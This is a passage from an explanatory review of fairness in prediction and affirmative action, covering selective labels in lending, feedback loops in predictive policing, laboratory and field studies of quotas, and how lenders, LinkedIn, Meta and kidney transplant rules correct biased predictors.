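Exploration can remove a gap only to the extent that the gap comes from mistaken estimates. If 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would repay a loan, a bank that explores will learn those rates. It may still lend more to group B than before, because selective labels can make a group look worse than it is, but the 20-point qualification gap will remain. In Coate and Loury's model, employers already know each group's true qualification rate, so they would learn nothing about it by experimenting.

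People must also draw the right conclusion from the outcomes they see. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025), a school and future employers hold a fixed belief that a student, Alice, has less natural ability than Bob, though the two are equally able. When Alice does better than expected, they conclude that studying works unusually well for her. If the school values effort, it then assesses her more closely, which makes her work harder, and her good results seem to confirm the explanation.

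Echenique and Li show that if employers reward only ability, Alice works harder than Bob and earns less. If employers also reward effort, the pay gap may close or even reverse while the stereotype about her ability remains. An equal outcome is therefore weak evidence that a stereotype has gone. In their model, more intensive assessment reduces the distortion but does not remove the mistaken belief about ability.

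### Why a fairness measure can read zero

Anyone who audits a predictor for fairness faces the same missing data. In the example of one bank and two groups, the unconstrained policy has true positive rates of 80 and 60 percent, so it violates equal opportunity by 20 points. But the bank learns whether people repay only if it approves them. It has therefore approved all 48 known repayers in group A and all 24 in group B, so both measured rates are 100 percent and the measured gap is zero.

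Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this always happens when an institution measures equal opportunity only among the people it accepted. Other measures can also mislead. The share of approved borrowers who repay is 86 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B. If the bank tightened group B's standard until it approved only 21 people, 18 of whom repaid, both shares would be 86 percent. An algorithm designed to equalise these shares could therefore appear to improve fairness by refusing more of group B, even though the true qualification rates would still be 60 and 40 percent.

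A bank can fill in the missing outcomes with a second model that predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid. The measured gap in qualification rates is then

true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of each group that the bank refuses and ε is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those people. The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the two groups. The bank refuses 70 of group B's 100 applicants, of whom 16 would have repaid. If the model predicted 36 instead, group B's estimated qualification rate would be 60 percent, the same as group A's, and the true 20-point gap would vanish from the report. The more people a bank refuses, the more its fairness figures depend on guesses.

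Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit two quantities at once. The true gap in qualification rates stays below 10 points, for example, if the measured gap and the distortion from wrong predictions each stay below 5 points. They estimate the distortion from people the institution accepted in the past, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. This estimate fails if the institution has never accepted anyone similar, so their algorithm encourages it to accept some applicants partly for the information they provide. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm came close to the fairness and performance of one given every true outcome. The method assumes that decisions depend only on recorded features, so it would be less reliable if a loan officer also used an unrecorded impression of the applicant.

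### When attention creates the records

When a lender refuses an applicant, it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid. Predictive policing systems instead add to their own data. They use past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then record more crime in those places. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this loop as an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

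An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, returns it to the urn and sends the only officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour. A district with more records therefore gets more patrols, which produce more records.

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. District A's share of patrols eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Through early luck alone, there is a 20 percent chance that one district ends up with more than 90 percent of the patrols. If crime rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. With a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in district A and 11 percent in district B, the system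 ends up sending the officer to district B every day. Ensign and colleagues argue that patrols should match each district's share of crime, which would give district B only 52 percent.

The error comes from counting incidents without adjusting for the number of patrols that found them. If 90 percent of patrols go to district A and crime is equally common in both districts, officers will find nine times as many incidents there. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding 90 percent of the incidents found in district A and 10 percent of those found in district B, so that the two districts add records at the same rate. This is the same idea as giving more weight to rarely selected applicants, and a police force can apply it without changing the prediction software.

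Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where the patrols go. In the 10-and-11-percent example, if reports had half the weight and matched the true crime rates, the paper's formula would give district B about 54 percent of the patrols, close to the correct 52 percent. But reporting rates vary between places. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, crime predictions based on victims' reports produced too few hotspots in districts with lower reporting rates.

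Ensign and colleagues tested their correction with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, comparing the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the top district should have received 57 percent of the patrols. Using only incidents that officers discovered, the urn model sent all patrols there, while the corrected version settled near the right share. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, patrol shares varied widely from run to run. With the correction, they still varied, but around the right level.

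### A simulation of Baltimore

The urn model does not show whether predictive policing is worse than what it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with a high density of past crime. PredPol also gives more weight to recent crimes, on the assumption that one crime temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. The researchers tested two versions of hot spots policing, one using a month of crime records and the other using at least a year.

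They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore from January 2019, running each of eight settings 20 times. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered (all types or only aggravated assault), and whether the records included residents' reports (none, or reports of 40 percent of crimes). Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers together had a 75 percent chance.

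On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues also compared each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime, and PredPol had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in six settings. But its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the one-month version of hot spots policing and in three with the longer version. By the last day, the longer version detected the most crime in six settings, so PredPol's advantage might disappear if the simulation ran for more days.

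The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. Police attention shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, and towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Even then, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. In some settings the racial gap narrowed for a while, but only because police attention was moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's. A longer run might have shown a gap opening in the opposite direction.

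The simulation treats recorded crimes as the true total, so it cannot correct for places where past policing left crimes unrecorded. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial, rather than a simulation, of a similar prediction model. It found that the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. But the trial did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated as the system learned from its own records.

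## What do experiments and real quotas show about effort and lasting gains?

Experiments and real quotas show how people respond to a rule, which simulations have to assume. This evidence bears on two disputes that theory leaves open: whether people in a favoured group make less effort to become qualified, and whether the group keeps its gains after the policy ends. The answers can differ because a quota might raise effort only while it lasts, or lower effort but still produce lasting gains by leaving employers better informed about the group.

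### Laboratory tests of the patronizing equilibrium

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, had people play the workers in Coate and Loury's model while a computer played the employers. Most of the model's predictions came true in the setting where it predicts that a quota will end the stereotype, but not in the setting where it predicts a patronizing equilibrium. The working-paper version, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), attributes subjects' overinvestment to a "certainty effect", a tendency to pay extra for a sure thing.

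Coate and Loury's example of a quota that fails shows how this could work. Once behavior under the quota has settled, an unqualified member of group B has an 80 percent chance of getting the better job, and a qualified member is certain to get it. Someone who weighs only the odds would put in effort of up to 0.2 to qualify. Someone who dislikes the 20 percent risk of missing the job would put in more, so the qualification rate would not fall as far as the model predicts.

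Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, ran a similar experiment with 90 students at Deakin University in Melbourne. They added the case missing from the earlier experiment, in which a quota is expected to make a group less qualified than before. They also studied what happened after the quota ended.

In each round, a subject saw a random cost between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to pay it to become qualified. A simulated employer then used Coate and Loury's three-result test to decide who got the better job, which was worth 100 points more than the basic one. The instructions described an "investment game" and did not mention discrimination or quotas. Subjects played ten rounds without a quota, 15 with one and ten after its removal, plus two practice rounds. The table compares the share who chose to qualify with the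 share the model predicts.

| Predicted effect of the quota | Before: predicted | Before: actual | During: predicted | During: actual | After: predicted | After: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the stereotype | 10% | 45% | 40% | 51% | 40% | 48% |
| Patronizing, but effort rises | 10% | 41% | 20% | 36% | 10% | 31% |
| Patronizing, and effort falls | 40% | 59% | 20% | 46% | 40% | 48% |

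In every case, subjects qualified more often than predicted. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that the subjects may have been too optimistic, or may have tried harder because they knew researchers were watching.

In the last row, the quota seems to have discouraged effort, as the model predicts. The drop is even clearer in the final three rounds of each phase, when 63 percent qualified before the quota, 38 percent during it and 50 percent afterwards. But some of the drop may have nothing to do with the quota, because subjects tended to invest less as the session went on and all went through the phases in the same order. After adjusting for this trend, the researchers found that the quota raised effort in the first two cases and had no significant effect in the third, though removing it still raised effort in the third.

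The adjusted result does not refute the model, because the estimate for the third case is too imprecise to rule out the predicted fall of 20 points. The adjusted result also depends on extending a trend from only ten rounds before the quota. A group that played every round without a quota would have given a better comparison.

The prediction of 20 percent also assumes that effort has already fallen to its equilibrium level. The simulated employers updated their beliefs after each round and accepted fewer of the workers who failed when more people qualified. With 46 percent qualified, they needed to accept about 63 percent of the workers who failed, compared with 75 percent in the predicted patronizing equilibrium. Qualifying was then worth about 30 points instead of 20. Over-investment therefore partly sustained itself by keeping the incentive to qualify stronger than predicted.

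The two experiments suggest that a generous quota can reduce effort, but by less than Coate and Loury's model implies. They provide little evidence about whether employers would give up a stereotype. Before the quota, the simulated employers in the third case kept treating the group as 40 percent qualified even though 59 percent of subjects chose to qualify. Real employers might have noticed and lowered their standard without a quota.

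### Why a small preference can encourage effort and a large one discourage it

How a preference affects a person's effort depends on how close it brings them to the cut-off. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 80 on an exam. Each student's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and studying raises the average by 10 points. Without studying, a middling student averages 50 and a strong one 75. The university then lowers the cut-off for the group both students belong to.

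| Preference | Cut-off | Middling student's chance without and with study | Gain from studying | Strong student's chance without and with study | Gain from studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0% and 2% | 2 points | 31% and 69% | 38 points |
| 10 points | 70 | 2% and 16% | 14 points | 69% and 93% | 24 points |
| 25 points | 55 | 31% and 69% | 38 points | 98% and 100% | 2 points |
| 50 points | 30 | 98% and 100% | 2 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

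A preference of 10 or 25 points gives a middling student more reason to study because it makes admission achievable, but it gives a strong student less reason because they would probably get in anyway. At 50 points, neither has much reason to study.

A group's average effort therefore depends on where most of its members stand relative to the cut-off. When a university is highly selective and most of the group is well below the cut-off, a moderate preference moves more people close to it than safely past it. Coate and Loury's failing quota, under which employers accepted most group B workers who failed, is more like the bottom row of the table.

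### When applicants compete for a fixed number of places

So far the cut-off has been a fixed score. Cotton and colleagues point out that Coate and Loury's model also has enough good jobs for an employer to promote everyone who meets the standard. A university, however, has a limited number of places. If it reserves some for a group, the group's best applicants still get them, so a student who stops working may lose a place to someone else in the same group. Universities also differ in quality, so a student who is sure of getting in somewhere can still gain by doing better.

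In such a contest, a quota mainly changes whom a student competes against. A student who has had worse schooling may give up if most rivals are far ahead. Cotton and colleagues call this a discouragement effect, and a quota can reduce it by letting students compete with others who have had similar disadvantages. Their model predicts that most of the disadvantaged group will then work harder, but its very best students will work less because they were already close to the top and have little to gain.

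The researchers tested this with 992 pupils aged roughly 10 to 14 at ten schools in Utah. The pupils took a practice version of a national mathematics exam and then had about two weeks to prepare for the real one. The top 30 percent in each contest won between $4 and $34, with larger prizes for higher scores. The researchers used grade levels in place of racial groups, treating the younger pupils in each pair of adjacent grades as disadvantaged because they had studied mathematics for one year less.

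The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of two contests. In the colour-blind contest, pupils from two grades competed for the same prizes. In the quota contest, pupils competed only within their own grade for its share of the prizes. Pupils could prepare on a practice website that recorded how long they used it.

Among the younger pupils, the quota raised the share who used the website from about 7 to 16 percent. It also raised average practice time, counting pupils who never logged on, from about 3 minutes to 8.5. The quota raised their exam scores by 0.62 points out of 25, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The older pupils' practice time and scores did not change significantly.

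Under the quota, the gap between the seventh and eighth grades also narrowed, from 0.44 standard deviations on the practice test to 0.09 on the final exam. In the colour-blind contest, it fell only from 0.50 to 0.37. The published version of the study reports that the performance of the most able pupils in the targeted group declined, as Cotton and colleagues had predicted.

These results are good evidence that a quota can increase effort, but weaker evidence that it increases lasting skill. The quota drew an extra 9 percent of the younger pupils to the website. If these pupils alone had raised the average score, each would have had to gain about seven points on an exam with an average below nine. Some pupils may have studied elsewhere, but many probably just concentrated harder on exam day. Cotton and colleagues acknowledge that exam-day effort may explain part of the gain.

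The experiment was also deliberately simple. The pupils had similar backgrounds, fewer than 1 percent were Black, and being in seventh grade carries no racial stigma. This let the researchers isolate the effect of competition, but real preferences may have other effects. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) cites an experiment by Anat Bracha and colleagues in which affirmative action could harm women's performance by reminding them of a negative stereotype, and another by Muriel Niederle and colleagues in which it encouraged women to enter a competition.

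The effect of a parity constraint on a predictor depends largely on whether the institution can select only a limited number of people. An employer that uses a score to fill ten posts is running a contest. A bank that lends to everyone above a threshold is closer to Coate and Loury's employers, and a parity constraint on the bank is more likely to make the score unimportant to applicants.

### Effort under real quotas and admissions preferences

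The contest in Utah lasted two weeks, but schoolwork takes years. In *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) studied a longer period, using a 2003 US Supreme Court ruling that allowed universities in three states to consider race again. In national data from the SAT college entrance exam, they found positive effects on both white students and students from under-represented minorities. In Texas, where they had school records, racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed.

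The improvements among minority students in Texas came mainly from the top half of the test-score distribution. The researchers say the policy increased the rewards of working most for these students. Students in the bottom half probably had little chance of admission with or without the policy. The Texas result can be consistent with the Utah study, in which the most able pupils in the favoured group did worse, because the top half of a state's minority students includes many who are close to the cut-off of a selective university, as well as a few who are certain to get in.

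The study shows that students respond to admissions rules years before they apply. It is less clear how much of the response came from students themselves and how much from encouragement by parents, teachers or counsellors. But the improvement in attendance suggests that students changed their own behaviour, since easier grading could not explain it. The improvement among white students is also consistent with competition for places, because stronger competitors give someone near the cut-off a reason to work harder.

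Khanna (2020), in *Does Affirmative Action Incentivize Schooling?*, studied India's much larger quotas, which reserve places in colleges and government jobs for disadvantaged social groups. Khanna compared changes in schooling between eligible people who were young enough to stay in school when the policy began and people who were ineligible or already too old. Khanna also compared states that applied the policy more or less strongly. The average student from an eligible group stayed in school about 0.8 years longer.

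UC San Diego's *Affirmative Action Incentivizes High Schoolers to Perform Better, New Research Shows*, an article about this research, reports that the policy helped narrow the education gap by about 40 percent over a decade and a half. It also reports that the policy was stronger in some states than in others, with Karnataka reserving more college places and jobs, relative to its eligible population, than Madhya Pradesh. Khanna suggests that students may also have stayed in school because they saw others from their group benefit. If so, not all of the increase in schooling was a direct response to better odds of getting a college place or job.

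Quotas for India's Scheduled Castes, a different set of groups, also raised education. *Affirmative action, education and gender* (Cassan, 2019) found that the main improvements were in literacy and secondary schooling. These stages come before college, so the gains cannot simply be students filling reserved college places.

The Indian results contrast with Fang and Norman's model of Malaysia, in which reserved public jobs weakened the incentive to acquire skills. The results probably differ because people often need a certain level of education to apply for a reserved place, which gives them a reason to reach that level. The quota may not give them a reason to learn more than the minimum, and data on years of schooling would not show whether they did.

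Some field evidence points the other way. In a study of quotas at Brazilian public universities, Juliano Assunção and Bruno Ferman found that the test performance of favoured students fell in Rio de Janeiro, where a state law reserved up to 40 percent of places for Black and mixed-race students. This fits the bottom rows of the cut-off example if the quota put many prospective applicants safely past the cut-off. Test scores and years of schooling also measure different things, and the same quota could lead some students to stay in school longer while allowing others to study less.

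In these studies, effort rises more often than it falls, and it rises most among people for whom a preference makes a difficult goal realistic. Effort tends to fall among people whom a preference makes nearly certain to succeed. A group average can hide both responses.

### What remains when a hiring subsidy ends

In the experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, a computer played the employers, so nobody's prejudice could change. Dianat and colleagues had people play both employers and workers. They randomly assigned 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine, to be firms, green workers or purple workers. In every round, a computer paired firms with workers. The worker decided whether to invest in training and the firm decided whether to hire, without knowing each other's choice.

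A firm gained 400 tokens by hiring a worker who had invested and lost 800 by hiring one who had not, so hiring was worthwhile only if the chance that the worker had invested was at least two-thirds. Workers who invested gained 200 tokens if hired and lost 400 if not, so they also needed at least a two-thirds chance of being hired. If workers expected to be hired and firms expected them to invest, both gained. But if workers expected rejection and firms expected no investment, workers did not invest and firms did not hire, so those expectations also proved correct.

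For the first ten rounds, the researchers made training so expensive for purple workers that it never paid off. They then gave everyone the same low cost for another ten rounds. Part of the gap remained, with 86 percent of green workers investing in training, compared with 61 percent of purple ones, and firms hiring 87 percent of green workers and 57 percent of purple ones.

The researchers then paid firms a subsidy for each purple worker they hired. Depending on the session, the subsidy was 200 tokens for ten rounds, 900 tokens for ten rounds, or 200 tokens for 20 rounds. The 900-token subsidy made it profitable to hire even a purple worker who had not invested. The final ten rounds had no subsidy. Throughout, the researchers asked firms how likely it was that their worker had invested, and rewarded accurate answers.

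In three of the 15 sessions, firms did not clearly discriminate once training costs were equal. The results below come from Dianat and colleagues' main analysis of the subsidy, which excludes those sessions.

| | 200 tokens, 10 rounds | 900 tokens, 10 rounds | 200 tokens, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple workers hired before the subsidy | 52% | 53% | 66% |
| Purple workers hired during it | 70% | 86% | 98% |
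| Purple workers hired afterwards | 42% | 47% | 76% |
| Green workers hired afterwards | 72% | 93% | 94% |
| Purple workers who invested afterwards | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Firms' average estimate that a purple worker had invested: before | 49% | 51% | 66% |
| During | 58% | 60% | 87% |
| Afterwards | 51% | 49% | 83% |

The firms' estimates explain why the short subsidies failed. To expect a profit from hiring a purple worker, a firm needed an estimate of at least 50 percent with the 200-token subsidy and 67 percent without it. The average estimate rose from 49 to only 58 percent, so hiring purple workers made sense to firms only while the subsidy lasted. The 900-token subsidy raised hiring much more but hardly changed what firms believed.

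In the first stage, a high training cost gave purple workers a reason never to invest for ten rounds, and this had a lasting effect. The large subsidy also ran for ten rounds and gave firms a reason always to hire purple workers, but its effect did not last. Purple workers were slow to take advantage of the subsidy and invested less than green workers even while it was in place. Firms that hired more purple workers therefore did not see enough of them invest to change their minds.

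The display may have made this worse, because it showed participants the average investment and hiring rates for each colour over all earlier rounds, including the ten in which purple workers could not profitably invest. A predictor trained on all past records would have the same problem, because old disadvantages would keep lowering a group's predicted performance after conditions had improved. But participants' estimates for purple workers were well above the displayed averages.

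The 20-round subsidy looks more successful, because firms' estimates stayed above 67 percent after it ended. Dianat and colleagues conclude that a policy has to last a long time to have lasting benefits. They also found that the 20-round subsidy had a stronger effect even in its first ten rounds, apparently because participants took its length into account.

This conclusion is weaker than it seems. Only three sessions of the longer subsidy remained in the main analysis, and firms in those sessions already had an average estimate of 66 percent before the subsidy began, just below the level at which hiring is profitable. A small improvement was therefore enough to make hiring worthwhile. When all 15 sessions are included, firms in the longer treatment hired 63 percent of purple workers both before and after the subsidy. The gap between the colours still fell from 20 points to 8, but only because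 firms hired fewer green workers.

Competition between workers would probably make lasting gains even harder to achieve, because a modest difference in beliefs can produce a large difference in hiring when a firm has only one post to fill. Dianat and colleagues used the firms' estimates to calculate what would happen if each firm had to choose between one green and one purple worker. Before the 900-token subsidy, 3 percent of firms would have chosen the purple worker. The share would have risen to 100 percent during the subsidy and returned to 3 percent afterwards. With the longer subsidy, it would have risen from 11 to 93 percent and then fallen to 25 percent.

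The experiment cannot show whether a guarantee of being hired reduces effort, because its design makes a patronizing equilibrium impossible. Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, training is worth most to a worker who is certain of being hired. This difference may explain why ending the policy lowered investment by purple workers in this experiment but raised investment in Feltovich and colleagues' third case. The laboratory results suggest that a guarantee is safer in jobs that reward skill after hiring, through bonuses or promotion, than in jobs that do not.

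### US employers after regulation ends

Firms in the laboratory could change their beliefs about purple workers but could not find better ways to judge them. Real firms can, which may help explain why a large study of US employers found more lasting effects.

US firms with sizeable federal contracts must follow affirmative-action rules, which include setting goals for hiring groups they under-employ. Conrad Miller's 2017 study, *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, compared workplaces that came under these rules, or left them, at different times. Five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing even after the rules stopped applying.

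Miller argues that the rules led employers to improve how they screened applicants. Better screening reduces the problem of noisy signals in Phelps's model, and an employer that has paid to develop it has little reason to abandon it when regulation ends. Dianat and colleagues cite Miller's result as evidence that temporary policies can help by improving hiring practices.

It is easier to establish that the gains persisted than to explain why, because staff records don't include what managers believe. Black employees might also recommend the firm to people they know, or managers might have lost a prejudice through experience. A firm might also keep following the rules in the hope of winning another federal contract. Whatever the reason, the gains did not depend on continued regulation, although 0.8 percentage points is a modest change.

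If Miller is right about screening, how an institution complies with a constraint matters as much as the constraint itself. A bank can meet a parity target by finding better evidence of creditworthiness, which gives it a more accurate predictor that it will want to keep. If it instead lowers group B's threshold, it learns little about individual applicants except from the extra loans.

The results were less encouraging in California, where voters passed Proposition 209 in 1996, banning affirmative action by the state government. A 2007 study by Caitlin Myers, cited by Feltovich and colleagues, found that minority employment in the state then fell sharply relative to the rest of the country. Both this result and Miller's could be correct. Miller studied individual workplaces that left the federal programme while it continued elsewhere, whereas Proposition 209 changed policy for a whole state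 at once and may also have changed what employers thought the public expected.

### Universities after race-conscious admissions end

Proposition 209 also barred the University of California from considering race in admissions, starting with students who entered in 1998. Zachary Bleemer's 2022 study, *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, followed people who applied between 1994 and 2002. It compared changes among Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants with changes among other applicants.

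After the ban, applicants from the under-represented groups went to less selective universities and were less likely to complete a degree. Between the ages of 24 and 34, they earned about 5 percent less a year, mostly because of lower earnings among Hispanic applicants. Some qualified students also stopped applying to the university.

The mismatch hypothesis predicts the opposite, so Bleemer's results are evidence that selection itself improved people's later welfare. They do not show whether the preference made students work more or less at school, because the study begins with people who had already decided to apply.

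The study also separates lasting gains for individuals from lasting gains for their groups. People the university admitted under the old policy seem to have kept their advantage in later life. But the next applicants from the same groups did not inherit it, and the gap in selection widened again as soon as the policy ended. In the terms used for the bank, years of preferences had improved many individual lives, but the unconstrained policy still selected the groups unequally.

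The Supreme Court had hoped the country would avoid this outcome. In its 2003 ruling, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Court expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years. Dianat and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Alan Krueger and colleagues that found only limited support for this prediction. In June 2023, 20 years after the earlier ruling, the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

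The effects on the next class varied widely. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Black students made up 5 percent of the class entering in autumn 2024, down from about 13 percent in previous years. At Yale, the share stayed at 14 percent. Universities can respond to such a ban by recruiting in new places, giving more weight to family income or reading essays differently, so figures for a single class do not show how much race had mattered in admissions before.

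It is also too early to judge the ruling's full effect on effort. Students who entered university in 2024 had completed most of their schoolwork before the Court decided the case. Those who started high school in autumn 2023, just after the ruling, will not enter university until autumn 2027. If the response that Akhtari and colleagues found in Texas also works in reverse, gaps in grades and attendance should widen among these students. Admissions figures alone would then combine the effects of losing the preference and of weaker preparation.

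## What is known about corrected predictors in actual use?

Most of the evidence on quotas comes from programmes that people ran by hand. For predictors, the longest record is in US lending. Anti-discrimination law has applied to lenders there for about 50 years, and they have used scoring models for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test these models. The study describes testing procedures but did not track what happened to borrowers.

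Lenders built the procedures around two legal ideas. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or deliberately using a stand-in for one. Disparate impact means harming a protected group through a rule that looks neutral, when the rule has no good business reason or a less harmful one would serve the business as well.

### How a lender checks a model

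A lender's fair-lending team first rates the risk of a new model. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the most testing, and those that affect customers less directly get less.

The team then reviews the model's inputs. It removes protected characteristics and anything closely correlated with them, and asks whether each remaining input has a sensible connection to creditworthiness. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs.

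For high-risk models, the next step is to compare outcomes between groups. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally don't record applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

If the disparity is large enough, the team looks for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most lenders in the study do this by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. Business managers then decide whether to adopt the alternative.

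The bank in the earlier example earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default. With one standard for everybody, its model approves 56 of 100 applicants in group A and 44 of 100 in group B. The table compares this model with two invented alternatives and with a lower standard for group B, the correction studied in most theoretical work.

| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Adverse impact ratio | Profit |
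|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, one standard | 56 | 44 | 0.79 | 40 |
| First alternative, one standard | 55 | 48 | 0.87 | 40 |
| Second alternative, one standard | 54 | 50 | 0.93 | 38 |
| Current model, lower standard for B | 56 | 56 | 1.00 | 28 |

The first alternative costs the bank nothing because it predicts repayment slightly better. It approves three more people than the current model, and 82 of its borrowers repay instead of 80. The second costs 5 percent of profit, so a bank that accepts at most a 2 percent loss would reject it and leave seven points of the selection gap in place.

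The bank also has no ratio that it must reach. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of a substantial difference, but the responsible agency calls this only a rule of thumb (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*). In lending, Black and colleagues found that firms set their own thresholds.

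The bank would have no financial reason to abandon the first alternative when regulation ended, as with the improved screening that Miller describes. But the usual tests compare approval rates, so they don't show whether the new model gives people in group B more reason to become creditworthy.

One lender in the study used a different test. It considered its model low-risk if the predicted gap in default rates between groups was no wider than the past gap. A model that reproduces a self-confirming stereotype would pass this test, and selective labels can distort the past default rates the test relies on.

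### Why the search often stops early

Many lenders don't let the people who build a model see data on race, for fear that it will influence the model. Some also withhold the test results. One engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers were told to change the model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because someone who tested 150 versions could infer a lot about the hidden data.

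Removing one input at a time also works poorly for complex models, because other inputs often carry the same information. Several interviewees considered the method outdated. Lenders kept using it partly because regulators had accepted it, whereas newer methods that use group data during training seemed to risk disparate treatment claims.

Disputes about performance stop other searches. Some lenders accept no loss of performance, and one vendor described modellers who objected to a change of 0.000001 in a standard measure of accuracy. Another interviewee found this inconsistent, since lenders may let an ageing model's performance fall by 2.5 to 5 percent before retraining it. Even when the fair-lending team finds a good alternative, an executive can decide that it isn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk.

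A lender can't search forever, and Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop. The lender should keep retraining as long as

value of a one-point reduction in the gap × expected reduction from one more model > cost of training it.

If a model costs $1,000 to train and a lender values each percentage-point reduction in disparity at $50,000, the lender should stop training models once it expects the next one to reduce the disparity by less than 0.02 points. The lender doesn't know this expected gain, so the method calculates an upper limit on it from the models already trained. In tests on public credit and housing data, the gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. Retraining the same kind of model is therefore cheap, but the gains soon become small, so a lender that wants a larger reduction has to change something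 else, such as the data it collects.

Black and colleagues' interviewees may have described their work too favourably, and none came from a small lender. But many criticised their own firms, and they agreed that regulators' routine examinations mattered more than the threat of lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, the firm would not review its models at all.

### Three corrections with published results

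LinkedIn corrects the order in which recruiters see candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (2019), by Sahin Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi, describes the method. If 40 percent of the people who match a search are women, the ranking must include at least two women in the first five places and four in the first ten. The method fills each place with the highest-scoring person left, unless that would put one gender below its minimum.

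LinkedIn's ranking for recruiters shows women in roughly the same proportion as among the people who match a search. This is close to demographic parity within that group, but if few women match, few appear in the results. LinkedIn tested the ranking for three weeks in 2018, randomly assigning recruiters to the old or the new version. The share of searches with representative results rose from about a third to 95 percent, while the numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the ranking for all recruiters. The published results don't show whether more women were hired, or whether more women later acquired the skills that recruiters search for.

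Meta's correction concerns who sees housing advertisements on Facebook. The US Department of Justice had accused the company of discriminating by race, ethnicity and sex in how it delivered them. Chien and colleagues report that, under a June 2022 settlement, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and had to develop a non-discriminatory system.

The new system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts Meta's bids to make the two groups more similar. If women make up half of the eligible audience but receive 62 percent of the views, the difference is 12 percentage points. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that Meta had until the end of that year to keep the difference to 10 points or less by sex for 91.7 percent of the covered advertisements, and by estimated race or ethnicity for 81 percent.

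Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They found that it reduced the differences between groups, but that advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allows this kind of levelling down because it limits the difference between groups without setting a minimum number of people who must see the advertisement. The evaluation measured who saw advertisements, not who later found a home.

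The third correction removed group membership from a formula. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a widely used 2009 formula raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16 percent. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 received an estimate of about 21 and so had to wait longer to qualify.

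In 2021, kidney specialists introduced a formula that does not use race. From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and to correct their waiting times. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time.

This is a large change in allocation, and it can greatly improve the later welfare of patients who get a kidney sooner. But it doesn't test the theories about effort, because patients don't use the formula to decide whether to develop kidney disease. The correction fixed a measurement that had made Black patients look healthier than they were. It resembles the case where a bank's score underrates a group.

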